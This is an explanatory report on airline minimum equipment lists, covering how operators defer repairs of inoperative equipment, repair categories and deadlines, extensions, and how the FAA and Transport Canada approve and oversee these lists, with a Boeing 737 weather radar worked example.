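# Minimum equipment lists: how airlines fly with deferred defects, and whether AI safeguards could use the same system

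## Why airliners may fly with broken equipment

A minimum equipment list (MEL) is an airline's regulator-approved list of the instruments and equipment that may be inoperative when an aircraft takes off. Each entry sets conditions for flying without the item and a deadline for repairing it. For example, an aircraft with a broken landing light might fly only in daylight until the airline replaces the lamp. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, requires operators to keep an approved list in their operations manuals, according to *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary.

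### The default rule

Without a minimum equipment list, almost any fault would ground the aircraft. Every airliner model has a type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design. An individual aircraft is airworthy only if it conforms to that design and is in a condition for safe operation. This US definition appears in *Statements about products, parts, appliances and materials* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness* reproduces ICAO's definition, which is nearly identical.

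The test requires an aircraft both to be safe to fly and to conform to its approved design, so a safe aircraft can still fail because something in that design has stopped working. In June 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told the manufacturer Beech Aircraft, in reply to a question, that everything installed must function as designed, for all operations, unless an approved minimum equipment list (MEL) provides otherwise. The agency cited that ruling in its *Minimum Equipment List (MEL) Requirements* (1991), the regulation that gave the American system its present legal form.

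Taken literally, a rule that everything aboard must work could ground a small aeroplane for a broken cigarette lighter, a popular example that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association uses in its *Legal Briefing*. Before 1991, operators of single-engine charter aircraft had no access to MELs, so any optional instrument they installed could ground them if it broke. The FAA thought this may have led some of them to put off buying equipment that would have made flying safer or more efficient. This was a supposition, and the FAA did not say how many operators had done so, but the rule does give operators a reason not to carry more than the minimum equipment.

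### Why regulators made an exception

The engineering case for an exception starts with redundancy. Airliners have more than one means of doing many jobs, so when one fails, the rest may be enough. The FAA based this point on experience, and also argued that some equipment isn't needed on a particular flight, such as de-icing gear where there is no ice or a landing light by day.

In other cases the flight has to change to suit the fault. *Minimum Equipment Lists* (Hessburg, 2000), an article for aircraft mechanics, gives the example of a failed pressurisation system. The aircraft can still fly safely if it stays at or below 10,000 feet, or if everyone aboard has supplemental oxygen. Most flights need pressurisation, but the altitude limit removes that need. Much of an MEL works this way, pairing a missing capability with a restriction that makes the capability unnecessary or less necessary.

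Wings, rudders, flaps, engines and landing gear do not appear on any MEL, according to the FAA's current guidance to airlines, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). The FAA held in 1991 that oil pressure and temperature gauges must also work at all times, unless the crew has another approved way of monitoring the engine. Under the regulation for airlines, in the eCFR, an MEL may not include equipment that the airworthiness requirements demand and that is essential for safe operation under all operating conditions, or equipment that the operating rules require for the specific kind of flight.

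In its January 1989 proposal for the new rule, the FAA also excluded from the lists any equipment required by an airworthiness directive, a binding order that a regulator issues to correct an unsafe condition in a design already in service. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, objected that a directive usually prescribes a permanent change to the hardware, and that other measures could often give the same protection for the few days a deferral lasts. The FAA partly conceded the point. Under the final rule of 1991, such equipment may go on a list if the directive itself allows it, but an airline cannot decide on its own that a temporary substitute is enough.

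The FAA has described the safety of aircraft flying under an MEL in different ways. In 1991 it said they still meet the safety requirements for certification. Its 2023 guidance refers to an "acceptable level of safety", which seems to be a looser standard. An aircraft that leaves with one of three identical units not working has less backup if a second one fails, even if two are plenty for normal flight.

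The case for minimum equipment lists was partly financial from the beginning. According to Hessburg, their original purpose was to let revenue flights continue until the airline could make repairs. He cites FAA figures for 1994 that put the annual cost of delays at $2.5 billion for airlines and $7 billion for passengers, with an average delay of about 14 minutes. Those figures cover delays in general, so they don't measure what the lists save. Parts can fail anywhere an aircraft flies, and an airline that could never postpone a repair would have to keep more spares and more mechanics at more airports. The FAA also counted fewer delays for passengers and shippers among the benefits of extending the system in 1991, though it could not put a figure on them.

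### How the system grew

The FAA dates the exception to 1953 for operations under part 121, the section of the regulations that now covers scheduled airlines, and to 1978 for multi-engine aircraft under part 135, which covers charter and commuter operators. Single-engine aircraft under part 135 were added by a March 1991 rule that took effect that June. The FAA had left them out because they were simpler and had less redundancy, there were a great many different models, and the agency lacked the staff to write a list for each.

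Inspectors of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the FAA's predecessor, largely settled the early lists airline by airline, and the results were uneven. According to Hessburg, one inspector would allow only the simplest equipment to be inoperative, while another, overseeing a different airline with the same model of aircraft, was far more lenient. Airlines complained of favouritism when they discovered that a competitor had an easier list. By the mid-1960s the FAA had taken central control and was publishing a single master list for each large aircraft type.

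The confusion continued under central lists. A national inspection study found what the FAA called considerable misunderstanding of the MEL concept, and some airlines had written procedures for flying with inoperative equipment that conflicted with the operating regulations. Part 121 was also vaguer on the subject than the rules for other operators. Besides admitting single-engine aircraft, the 1991 rule therefore replaced the airlines' old provision with wording that matched everyone else's. The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, had objected that its members had worked with the existing text for more than 30 years and that a change might itself cause confusion.

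### Master list, airline list and deferral

The master minimum equipment list (MMEL) for an aircraft type identifies which items may be inoperative and under what conditions, regardless of who operates the aircraft. In the US, a board of FAA inspectors and technical specialists develops the list from the manufacturer's proposal. Since January 2026, manufacturers have been able to handle the board's administration and publish the list themselves, subject to FAA approval, under a procedure described in the FAA's *Original Equipment Manufacturer (OEM) Managed Flight Operations Evaluation Board (FOEB)* (2026).

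Each airline then writes its own MEL from the master list, fitted to its installed equipment and routes. The airline's MEL may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and it must be more specific. The FAA gives the example of distance measuring equipment, a radio aid that shows pilots how far they are from a ground station. The master list permits it to be inoperative with only the remark "As required by 14 CFR", which refers to the whole body of aviation regulations. An airline may not copy that remark. It must work out what the regulations require and write a condition the crew can act on, such as staying below flight level 240 (roughly 24,000 feet).

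The list permits what the FAA calls deferral, which means that the airline delays a repair and keeps operating with a required item inoperative, within a set repair interval and under the conditions attached to that item. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the airline's list must work, so an item left off by mistake grounds the aircraft if it breaks. The airline can use the list to defer a repair only before the pilot applies power for take-off. If something breaks after that, the crew follows the flight manual and its checklists, and the airline must repair or defer the item before the next take-off.

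The lists also mostly cover faults one at a time, so airlines rely on judgement for combinations that the written rules don't cover. ICAO's definition of a master list refers to items that "individually" may be unserviceable at the start of a flight. SKYbrary explains that in most cases neither list can deal with several faults in unrelated systems. Staff should check each entry for conflicts with the others, and the captain then decides whether to accept the aircraft. The FAA also asks airline staff to consider how another failure in flight would affect an aircraft that already has several deferred items.

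### Missing parts and nonessential furnishings

A separate list, the configuration deviation list (CDL), covers external, nonstructural parts that are missing from the aircraft, while the minimum equipment list covers equipment that is present but broken. According to the FAA, the CDL grew out of what the industry called a "missing parts list", a record of parts found missing when an aircraft landed. The manufacturer draws up the CDL, usually while certifying the design, and the FAA's certification engineers approve it. Each missing part may carry a fuel or performance penalty, which the airline must include in its flight planning.

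The other arrangement is for nonessential equipment and furnishings (NEF), meaning items with no effect on safe operation under any conditions. It began as a scheme for passenger convenience items in the cabin, galleys and lavatories, and the FAA later widened it to the whole aircraft, including the flight deck. These items don't need entries in the master list, but the airline needs an approved procedure for deciding whether an item is nonessential. It has to consider whether the broken item could start a fire, give off smoke, interfere with a required system, or add to the crew's work at a critical moment. The FAA also bars airlines from using the programme for a component of something that the MEL already covers, which stops them from using it to avoid the MEL's stricter rules. Some items that seem minor do not qualify as nonessential, including the ashtray on the outside of a lavatory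 door.

### Legal form

In US law, an MEL is a change to an aircraft's approved design rather than a waiver by which the regulator overlooks a breach. Under the eCFR's regulation for airlines, an approved MEL "constitutes an approved change to the type design without requiring recertification". For a private operator, the list and the FAA's letter authorising its use together form a supplemental type certificate, which the agency also uses to approve major modifications to aircraft, under the eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment*.

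When the FAA proposed this wording, manufacturers feared that if every entry changed the design, the FAA might demand full certification for each one. The Aerospace Industries Association suggested calling the list an approved "deviation" instead. The FAA kept the word "change" but stated in the rule that no recertification would follow. It reasoned that an aircraft flying under the list is temporarily in a legitimate design configuration.

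The law forbids operating an aircraft that is not airworthy, and an airworthy aircraft must match its approved design. The minimum equipment list (MEL) adds a second approved version of that design, with the item inoperative and all the attached conditions met. If a mechanic skips a required step, or a crew climbs above the altitude the entry allows, the aircraft matches neither version. The FAA then considers it not airworthy, and its legal position is the same as if the airline had no list. But Hessburg points out that a mechanic who releases an aircraft with properly deferred items commits no violation, because the MEL is part of the airline's approved manual.

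The list cannot exempt an airline from an operating regulation. If the list does not cover a fault, the operator must repair it or obtain a special flight permit, a separate authorisation from the FAA. ICAO's system has much the same effect. An operator may not fly an aircraft that fails to comply with its MEL unless the national authority explicitly permits it, and according to SKYbrary, the authority will not permit anything outside the master list's conditions.

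### The people involved

This report refers often to four parties. The regulator assigns officials called principal inspectors to oversee each airline and approve its MEL. Maintenance control, the airline's central engineering desk, verifies that an aircraft is airworthy and passes on the details of any deferred items before the aircraft enters service. The dispatcher is a licensed member of the ground staff who plans the flight with the captain. A scheduled US airline flight cannot normally start without the dispatcher's authorisation. The captain commands the aircraft, makes sure that faults from each flight are entered in the maintenance log, and checks their status before the next flight.

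Under the eCFR's *Flight Operations*, the captain and dispatcher share responsibility for planning, delaying or releasing a flight. Both sign the release, and the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. They must still make that judgment when the MEL allows a defect to be deferred, so a captain who is concerned about a deferred item on a particular night and route may insist that the airline repair it first.

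## How one deferral works, from fault to repair deadline

Suppose a Boeing 737-800 lands at 10 a.m. on 26 January and the captain reports that the weather radar, which shows pilots the storms ahead, has stopped working. The aircraft is due to leave within the hour. A few lines in the airline's minimum equipment list (MEL) determine whether it can go, on which routes and for how many more days. The airline will have based those lines on the FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* (2026) for the Boeing 737.

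### The entry for weather radar

The master list sorts equipment by system, under chapter numbers that the whole industry uses. Chapter 32 covers landing gear, chapter 33 lights and chapter 34 navigation, where weather radar is item 15. On some 737s the radar also looks for windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction that is most dangerous near the ground. For those aircraft the entry gives the airline three options, with the remarks condensed here:

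| Option | Repair category | Number installed | Number required for dispatch | Remarks or exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34-15-01A | B | – | 0 | (O) Regulations do not require weather radar; the airline has alternate procedures and uses them |
| 34-15-01B | C | – | 0 | (O) Both conditions above, and the reactive windshear warning works normally |
| 34-15-01C | D | – | 1 | One remaining weather radar works normally |

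The repair category is a letter that sets how long the item may stay broken. Category B allows three days, C allows ten and D allows 120, while an A item has its own limit in the remarks. A dash under "number installed" means the quantity varies between aircraft. The next column gives the smallest number that must work at take-off. A zero there means the aircraft may leave with no working radar, but only if it meets the conditions in the last column.

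The FAA calls those conditions provisos, and the airline must comply with every one. The symbol (O) means the airline must also carry out an operational procedure when it plans or flies the trip, and (M) means it must carry out a maintenance procedure before flight. Some entries end with a note. According to the FAA's guidance, notes help airlines comply but are not provisos. The note for the three-day radar option, for example, recommends that crews review how to avoid windshear and recover from it.

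The ten-day option, unlike the three-day option, requires the reactive windshear warning to work. The radar searches for windshear ahead, while the reactive system responds once the aircraft has flown into it. The FAA's entry for the reactive warning likewise allows ten days if the radar's windshear detection works and three if it does not. The list doesn't include reasons, but the deadlines seem to depend on how much protection against windshear the aircraft still has. The 120-day option is for aircraft with a second radar, which lose only a spare.

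The airline must meet a proviso for as long as the item stays broken. Under the eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, an aircraft may take off with broken equipment only if the airline meets all the applicable conditions in its MEL. If the reactive warning failed on the sixth day of the ten-day radar option, the airline could no longer use that option, even though four days remained.

### From the logbook to take-off

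The process starts with the captain's entry in the maintenance log. The FAA defines the day of discovery as the calendar day on which someone recorded the malfunction, so the repair deadline is counted from the log entry rather than from when a pilot first noticed the problem, and an unrecorded fault has no deadline.

Next, maintenance staff identify what has failed so they know which row of the list applies. The FAA reserves this kind of diagnosis for qualified maintenance personnel unless it has approved another arrangement. The list has separate rows for some of the radar's functions, such as stabilisation, which keeps the antenna level as the aircraft pitches and banks. Another row covers automatic tilt, which the airline may defer repairing for ten days if the crew can still tilt the antenna by hand. If the fault matches nothing in the airline's MEL, the aircraft stays on the ground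 until it is repaired.

If only the stabilisation has failed, the airline has ten days to repair it and must complete an (M) procedure. Someone must verify that the antenna scans horizontally with the tilt set to zero, and the manual tilt control must work normally. This procedure confirms that the rest of the radar is still usable. Other (M) procedures disable the broken part. For example, a 737 may fly with one of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, out of service. The airline must deactivate the failed unit, and the crew may not use the associated autopilot, autothrottle or flight director for the approach and landing.

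Some deferrals require maintenance procedures that the airline must repeat until it makes the repair. When the flight deck's brake pressure indicator fails, the FAA's list requires the airline to check the brakes' reserve of hydraulic pressure once each day the aircraft flies. When the warning light for the unit that monitors landing gear and door sensors fails, someone must check that unit for faults before each departure. Missing even one of these checks puts the aircraft outside its approved condition.

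The master list marks where a procedure is needed but does not give the steps. Boeing publishes recommended steps in a companion document, the *Dispatch Deviations Guide*. Each airline must establish its own procedures, and usually bases them on these recommendations. People other than mechanics may perform some of the procedures if they are trained and authorised to do so, but the FAA advises that maintenance staff should handle any that involve tools, test equipment or specialised skill.

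The airline then labels the broken item. Transport Canada's *Master Minimum Equipment List / Minimum Equipment List Policy and Procedures Manual* (2025) requires a placard for every inoperative item. The placard should be beside the affected control or indicator where practicable, or otherwise in plain view on the flight deck. Once the airline has fixed the defect, it must remove and account for the placard. In the US, the airline's plan for managing deferrals includes placarding instructions and samples. Sometimes a proviso requires a specific placard. For example, if passengers in one seat cannot read a lighted seat-belt sign, the airline may fly with the seat blocked and marked "DO NOT OCCUPY".

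The (O) procedure comes next. For the radar, it is whatever alternate procedures the airline has written. For other items, it can change how the crew flies. On newer 737s, a system brakes the wheels as the landing gear retracts. If that system fails, the crew leaves the gear down for two minutes after take-off, and the airline calculates take-off performance as though the gear stayed down. Flight crews normally perform (O) procedures, but dispatchers perform some of them. In the FAA's example, a satellite navigation unit has failed, so the dispatcher has to plan the flight along conventional airways.

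The dispatcher then adds the deferred item to the dispatch release and plans the flight around its limits. The FAA lists 19 kinds of limit to consider, including altitude, fuel, weight, weather and braking. For example, a 737 with one of its two air-conditioning units out of service must stay at or below flight level 250, about 25,000 feet. Jets burn more fuel at lower altitudes, so the aircraft may need more fuel or a lighter load. If the airline issued the release before the fault appeared, the captain and dispatcher must amend it.

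Whether the 737 can fly with a broken radar depends largely on the weather, so it might be free to fly to one city that morning but not to another. US dispatchers may not release a flight unless they are thoroughly familiar with the reported and forecast weather along the route, according to the eCFR. The rules also require that the pilot have access to records identifying the broken equipment.

Once the aircraft is flying again, the airline has to make sure that the repair happens. The FAA expects the airline to have a system for tracking when it deferred each item and when it completed the repair. A supervisor should review how many deferred items each aircraft has and, for each one, the reason for the delay, its length and the expected repair date. The airline also needs a plan to bring the part, the mechanic and the aircraft together at the same place and time. If the part is unavailable,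 someone should confirm that it is actually on back order and has a firm delivery date.

The deferral ends when the repair works. If the defect persists after an attempted repair, the deadline still runs from the original day of discovery, according to Transport Canada. If the item works normally and later fails again, the airline logs a new defect with a new repair interval, provided that its staff followed and documented proper fault-finding. This distinction is hard to apply to intermittent faults, because the item may pass a test on the ground and fail again in the air. An airline that accepts the test as proof of repair gets a new interval each time the fault returns.

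### Why the airline must write its own conditions

An airline could not copy the FAA's radar entry into its own MEL. The entry allows an airline to defer the whole radar only if "weather radar is not required by 14 CFR" (the federal aviation regulations) and "alternate procedures are established and used". The FAA tells its inspectors not to approve airline lists that contain general statements of either kind, or the phrase "procedures do not require its use".

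The FAA writes the master list in general terms because airlines, charter companies and other operators fly the same aircraft under different rules. Each airline has to replace those terms with conditions its crews can check.

The rule on weather radar, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Airborne weather radar equipment requirements*, requires airlines to have approved radar installed in nearly all transport aircraft and sets separate conditions for dispatching them. A captain told only that the aircraft may fly with broken radar when the regulations don't require it would have to remember those conditions and apply them to the day's flight. The airline might instead write that the aircraft may not fly where thunderstorms are forecast, and set out what the crew should do if storms develop anyway.

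In the FAA's example of distance measuring equipment, the captain and dispatcher need only seconds to check a limit of flight level 240 against the planned altitude. The current 737 master list has a slightly different, general remark for this equipment, which allows any units "in excess of those required by 14 CFR" to be inoperative. It shows dashes for both the number installed and the number required. An airline has to replace those dashes with numbers, or with another method that the FAA accepts, and rewrite the remark.

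Flight crews must have direct access to the MEL at all times before take-off, and the FAA does not accept a telephone call, a radio message or a data link as a substitute. The crew therefore needs wording precise enough to apply without help. Transport Canada similarly points out that aircraft do not carry copies of the regulations and that crews could misinterpret them. It wants a short explanation of how the regulation applies to the airline, and it discourages pasting in the regulation itself. An airline may still misread the law when it writes the condition, but an inspector can then check a specific sentence.

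### Counting the days

The day of discovery does not count towards the repair interval. In the FAA's worked example, an airline records a fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, so the interval begins on 27 January. A category B item must be repaired within three consecutive calendar days, by the end of 29 January, and a category C item within ten, by the end of 5 February. The airline therefore has an extra week to repair the 737's broken radar because the reactive windshear warning still works.

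The same method gives the limits below, including the longest deferral possible with one maximum-length extension. The category D dates are for a non-leap year.

| Category | Repair interval | Fault recorded on 26 January expires at the end of | After one full extension | Calendar days in all, including the day of discovery | Who may grant that extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stated in the entry | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | FAA |
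| B | 3 days | 29 January | 1 February | 7 | Airline |
| C | 10 days | 5 February | 15 February | 21 | Airline |
| D | 120 days | 26 May | 23 September | 241 | FAA |

The time of the log entry matters because the repair limit doesn't include the day the fault is recorded. The FAA describes the category B limit as 72 hours, but a fault recorded just after midnight can go unrepaired for almost 96 hours, and one recorded just before midnight for little more than 72. The limit for the 10 a.m. fault in the example is 86 hours. This variation of up to a day matters far more for a three-day item than for a 120-day one.

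The intervals for B, C and D run on calendar days, whether or not the aircraft flies. Many category A entries instead use flight-days, which are calendar days on which the aircraft begins at least one flight. The 737's ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are dangerously close to terrain, has a limit of two flight-days. If the airline records that fault on 26 January, flies the aircraft on the 27th, parks it on the 28th and flies it again on the 29th, the limit expires at the end of the 29th. Flight-days limit how many days the aircraft can fly without the equipment, but they do not force the airline to repair a parked aircraft.

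Some category A limits use flights, engine cycles or hours, and start when the airline defers the item. Category A repairs vary in urgency. Certain faults in the 737's engine and navigation displays have a limit of one flight-day. But if the aircraft's transponder stops sending some optional data to air traffic control, the FAA's list gives the airline until the end of the next heavy maintenance visit, which may be much more than ten days away.

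An entry may also dictate where the airline makes the repair. The altitude alerting system warns pilots as they approach or leave their assigned altitude. If it fails, the airline has three flight-days to get the aircraft to an airport that the MEL designates for repairing or replacing it. The aircraft may not depart from any such airport until the airline has repaired or replaced the system.

Transport Canada allows a repair interval to expire during a flight because it treats the MEL as governing departures. An aircraft that takes off at 11 p.m. on the last permitted day can finish that flight, but the airline must repair the item or obtain an extension before the aircraft leaves again. The FAA's wording, that the aircraft "may not be operated beyond the specified period", looks stricter. If the FAA shortens the repair interval for an item that an airline has already deferred, the airline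 may keep the original interval for that deferral.

The intervals are maximums, and both regulators want repairs sooner where possible. The FAA says an MEL is not a way to operate with broken equipment indefinitely. But an airline that takes all ten days for every category C item still meets the deadline, so the deadline is easier to enforce than the request for earlier repairs.

### Extensions

An airline may reach the deadline without the part. For category B and C items, the FAA authorises US airlines to extend the deadline once, by no more than the original interval. The airline's procedures must set out who can approve an extension and how. Under FAA guidance, the airline should notify its local FAA office within 24 hours of approving the extension. The FAA does not have to agree first, but it may withdraw the privilege if it sees evidence of abuse.

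A category C deferral of the broken radar that began on 26 January could therefore continue until the end of 15 February on the airline's own authority. The airline would need the FAA's permission to continue past that date, as it would for any extension of a category A or D item. The requirement makes sense for category A, where many of the limits are short and specific to the item. For category D, it means an airline needs permission to leave an item unrepaired for more than four months.

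Transport Canada has different rules for extensions. Canadian airlines cannot extend category A deadlines. If an airline cannot meet one, it can seek a flight permit to move the aircraft to a repair base without passengers or cargo. Category B, C and D items can each get one extension, no longer than the original repair interval. An airline with the necessary approval can grant these extensions itself, including for category D, but must tell its inspector within one working day. Other airlines must apply to the inspector first.

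The Canadian manual also requires that the reason for an extension be beyond the airline's control, such as a manufacturer's shortage of parts. Airlines may not use extensions as a normal way of scheduling repairs. Each extension needs a form stating the reason and an entry in the aircraft's journey log, and the airline must keep records of it for 36 months. Maintenance and flight operations must both agree that the extension is warranted. An inspector who finds the justification inadequate can cancel the extension.

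Canada also allows extensions beyond the first one because of continuing problems in the global supply chain, according to the manual. Their length isn't fixed and depends mainly on when the supplier has committed to deliver the part, plus the time needed to install it. The airline must show that it has tried every reasonable alternative and explain how it will avoid asking for another extension. Airlines that can approve their own extensions may also approve these, subject to the same notice of one working day and the inspector's later review.

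An airline cannot extend a deferral if nobody makes the part any more and no supplier will commit to providing it. A manufacturer's letter stating that it has no technical objection doesn't count as support for an extension. If a category D item is still broken after 240 days, Transport Canada advises its inspectors to consider having the airline remove the equipment. According to the manual, category B extensions are typically the riskiest.

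Canada is therefore stricter than the US on category A and more lenient on category D and on repeated extensions. The Canadian system relies more on the airline's written reasons, which an inspector might not read until after the aircraft has flown. A US airline can extend a repair deadline only once on its own authority, whatever the reason for the delay.

### Faults on the way to the runway

The FAA requires the airline to repair or defer any defect found before take-off, so if the radar fails after the aircraft has left the gate, the flight may not continue under its existing release. The captain contacts the dispatcher and maintenance control, and they decide together what to do.

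The aircraft must return for repair if the item is not in the MEL, or if the weather, fuel or weight on that flight makes the fault dangerous. It may also return so that staff can complete the (M) or (O) procedure. The FAA can also approve pilots to complete certain deferrals themselves, in coordination with dispatch and maintenance, without returning to the gate. The pilots may not troubleshoot beyond what the airline's approved procedures allow. If the deferral affects altitude, performance, fuel or weight, the dispatcher must calculate a new flight plan and issue a new or amended release.

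On the 737, a partial radar fault could delay a flight longer than a complete radar failure. The master list requires no maintenance procedure when the whole radar is out, so a crew with the right approval might complete that deferral on the taxiway. A fault in the stabilisation function requires a check of the antenna, and if the airline's MEL assigns that check to a mechanic, the aircraft cannot take off until the mechanic has done it.

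The American cut-off for deferrals is when the pilot applies take-off power, while Transport Canada's is the start of the take-off roll. These usually happen almost together, but a pilot who holds the brakes while the engines build up power has passed the American cut-off but not yet the Canadian one.

After the cut-off, the crew relies on its checklists. The eCFR forbids the captain to continue towards the destination if either the captain or the dispatcher believes the flight cannot finish safely, unless the captain sees no safer course, in which case continuing counts as an emergency. For example, a radar failure might not affect the flight in clear air but could require a diversion near a line of storms.

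### Equipment that no list may include

Some faults cannot be deferred under an MEL, because the regulations generally bar MELs from including essential equipment or equipment required by an airworthiness directive or the operating rules. The FAA's guidance also excludes items on the type certificate data sheet, the official summary of the approved design.

Some airworthiness directives allow an aircraft to keep flying only if certain other equipment works. The airline then cannot defer repairs to that equipment, even if the MEL would normally allow it. The limitations and emergency procedures in the flight manual override the MEL in the same way.

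These exclusions are narrower than they seem. The FAA names landing gear among the obvious items that no MEL includes, yet the 737 master list has a chapter on landing gear. One entry covers the system that raises and lowers it. An airline may defer that system for three days if it secures the gear down and follows the flight manual's instructions for flying that way. The airline defers only the ability to retract the gear, so the aircraft still has wheels to land on.

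Airlines can also sometimes defer equipment that the operating rules require. The FAA's entry for radio altimeters on the oldest 737s includes an option for flights where the regulations do not require a ground proximity warning system, which implies that they require it on others. Yet the entry for the warning system itself allows two flight-days without it and does not limit this to flights where the system is optional. According to the FAA's *N 8900.694*, a 2024 notice to inspectors, equipment that specific operating rules require must work "unless otherwise approved by the Administrator", the head of the FAA. The two flight-days appear to be such an approval. An airline therefore cannot tell from the regulation alone whether it may defer a required item, and must check for an entry in the master list.

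If the list does not allow a deferral, the eCFR rule allows the aircraft to fly under a special flight permit, even when the broken equipment is essential in all conditions or required by the operating rules. This allowance does not cover equipment that an airworthiness directive requires to work.

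## Who writes, approves and checks the lists

In the US, the manufacturer usually proposes an entry, which the FAA must accept for the master list. The airline then adapts the entry for its own crews, and its FAA principal inspector must approve the result before the airline can defer a repair.

### The board that develops the master list

A manufacturer usually proposes a master list while the FAA is still certifying the aircraft. The proposal goes to a Flight Operations Evaluation Board, made up of technical specialists, engineering representatives and FAA safety inspectors. The board develops the master list from the manufacturer's version and later works on revisions. Before the manager of the Aircraft Evaluation Division can approve the list, three other parts of the FAA must agree to it: the divisions that set standards for airlines, for aircraft maintenance, and for general and commercial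 aviation.

Under the FAA's *Aircraft Evaluation Division Delegation of Authority* (2026), that manager sets up the board for each aircraft and chooses its members, or delegates the job to an office within the division. The division employs inspectors, safety analysts and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It also reviews reports of faults in service, helps draft airworthiness directives and assists accident investigators when they ask. The office that allows an item to be inoperative therefore receives evidence about how the equipment performs, although a report of a failed part may not show how later flights went without it.

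The FAA asks for public comment whenever it adds or deletes an item on a master list, according to a statement reproduced in aviation.travel's *FAA seeks public comments on Boeing 737 MAX Master Minimum Equipment List*. While the 737 MAX was out of service, the agency allowed 30 days for comments on a revised list for that aircraft. It also posted a revised list for the previous generation of 737, because the two share some systems. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Draft Documents Open for Comment* included two draft master lists at the end of December 2025. The agency also publishes final comment logs, including one for a Honda aircraft on its *Flight Standards Service* page.

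### What a proposal must show

An airline may want to defer an item that the master list leaves out. It can petition the Aircraft Evaluation Division, directly or through its local FAA office, and the board then evaluates the request. The FAA asks for 16 kinds of information with each proposal and may reject one that it considers poorly justified. Several are matters of record, such as a description of the system, the rules that require it and any conflict with the flight manual or an airworthiness directive. Others make the applicant think through a flight without the item:

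- What is the effect of dispatching the aircraft with the item inoperative?
- What takes over the item's function?
- What is the next most critical failure, meaning the further fault that would then do the most harm?
- How much does the crew's workload increase, and what would reduce the resulting risk?
- Does any emergency procedure depend on the item, and what could the aircraft still do in an emergency?
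- Which maintenance and operational procedures must staff carry out?

The 737, for example, has two air-conditioning units, which also supply the air that pressurises the cabin. If one is out of service, the other takes over its function. The next most critical failure is presumably the loss of that second unit, which would force the crew to descend. The master list's altitude limit of about 25,000 feet shortens that descent, though it doesn't prevent the second failure.

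The 16 items do not include a probability, so an applicant can describe the next most critical failure without estimating how often it happens. The board must judge whether the description is convincing or ask for more. The applicant has to consider only one further failure, and the analysis, like the lists themselves, starts from a single broken item.

### Equipment added after certification

An airline that installs new equipment on an aircraft in service may not defer repairs to that equipment until the FAA approves a revised MEL. The company that designs a modification can ask the FAA to decide whether repairs may be deferred while certifying the modification. If nobody asked then, the airline may still get permission later. The Aircraft Evaluation Division publishes letters that allow deferrals for particular modifications, and airlines with those modifications can use the letters to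 amend their MELs.

If the master list already covers that kind of item in general terms, such as "autopilot" or "passenger seat", the airline's principal inspectors can evaluate the new version themselves. The airline must first use its safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards, to show that the deferral creates no hazard in its operation. If an inspector believes it does create a hazard, the FAA treats the item as ineligible. The inspectors cannot consider an item that the Aircraft Evaluation Division has already refused, which stops an airline from taking a rejected proposal to another office.

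The FAA can also permit a deferral on many aircraft types at once by issuing a policy letter known as a global change, without first revising every master list. It may do this when a new regulation requires new equipment, for example. Airlines don't have to adopt the change until it appears in the master list for their aircraft. Those that adopt it must copy the applicable conditions word for word. Most global changes have an expiry date.

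### The inspector's approval

Each airline has FAA principal inspectors for operations, maintenance and avionics (the aircraft's electronic equipment). The operations inspector approves the MEL after consulting the others. Only the local office responsible for the airline reviews and approves the MEL, according to the FAA's *N 8900.625* (2022).

Along with the MEL, the airline must send the FAA a current equipment list for each aircraft model, training material for flight and ground staff, and any manuals that the MEL refers to, including the procedures crews use to report faults. Inspectors first check that the package is complete, then normally finish a full review within 90 days. They compare the MEL with the master list, the regulations, the flight manual and the airline's other authorisations. They check that the quantities match the equipment aboard, that no repair interval is longer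 than the master list allows, and that the (M) and (O) procedures are complete. If they doubt that a procedure would keep a flight acceptably safe, they can ask for more instructions. The airline must correct any deficiencies before the operations inspector signs.

This process still relies on individual judgement, as the early lists did. The master list now limits how lenient an inspector can be, but two inspectors could disagree about how much detail an entry needs.

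Airlines must also adopt compulsory changes to the master list. The FAA gives compulsory revisions a new number and optional ones a letter, so an airline must adopt revision 6 but may ignore 5a. After a compulsory revision, the airline should submit its amended MEL within 90 days, and the inspectors then have another 90 days to finish their review. If both take the full 90 days, a stricter condition could take about six months to reach the crews. The FAA may set a shorter deadline when it stops allowing airlines to defer an item.

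The local office can also require a revision, for example if it finds a deficiency in the airline's procedures. It must explain its reasons in writing and allow 90 days, or less if safety could suffer. Airlines may start revisions themselves, sometimes because of their own safety data or voluntary reports from employees.

However, the inspector does not see every change that affects a deferral. If an MEL entry lists the maintenance steps, any change to them needs FAA approval. But the entry may refer mechanics to the current version of a maintenance manual that the FAA has approved or accepted. The airline can then change the steps in the manual without having the MEL approved again. Inspectors don't have to review the MEL after every manual update, but a mechanic may follow a different procedure from the one the inspector read.

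### OpSpec D095 and the management programme

An airline may take off with inoperative equipment only if it has both an approved list and OpSpec D095, an authorisation in the operations specifications that the FAA issues to each airline. D095 lists the aircraft covered, sets the maximum repair intervals and states the conditions for extending them. It also requires the airline to run a management programme that gets deferred items repaired, though the FAA treats its advice on designing that programme as non-binding.

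The programme covers tracking dates, the supervisor's review of delays and planning parts after every deferral. The FAA also wants the airline to list the people who manage deferrals and those who may authorise one, describe the managers' duties by job title, and explain how it trains staff and grants the authority to defer. The airline also needs procedures for coordinating maintenance, flight operations and dispatch. Otherwise a mechanic could correctly defer an air-conditioning unit while a dispatcher, unaware of the resulting altitude limit, planned the flight at its usual altitude.

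These documents show an inspector whether the airline has given someone the job of questioning late repairs, but not whether that person does it. To find out whether a supervisor is signing each morning's review without asking about delays, the inspector would have to compare logbook entries, parts orders and repair dates. The FAA's guidance asks airlines to report extensions but not ordinary deferrals, so if an airline completes every repair on the last permitted day, the inspector can see that pattern only in the airline's own records.

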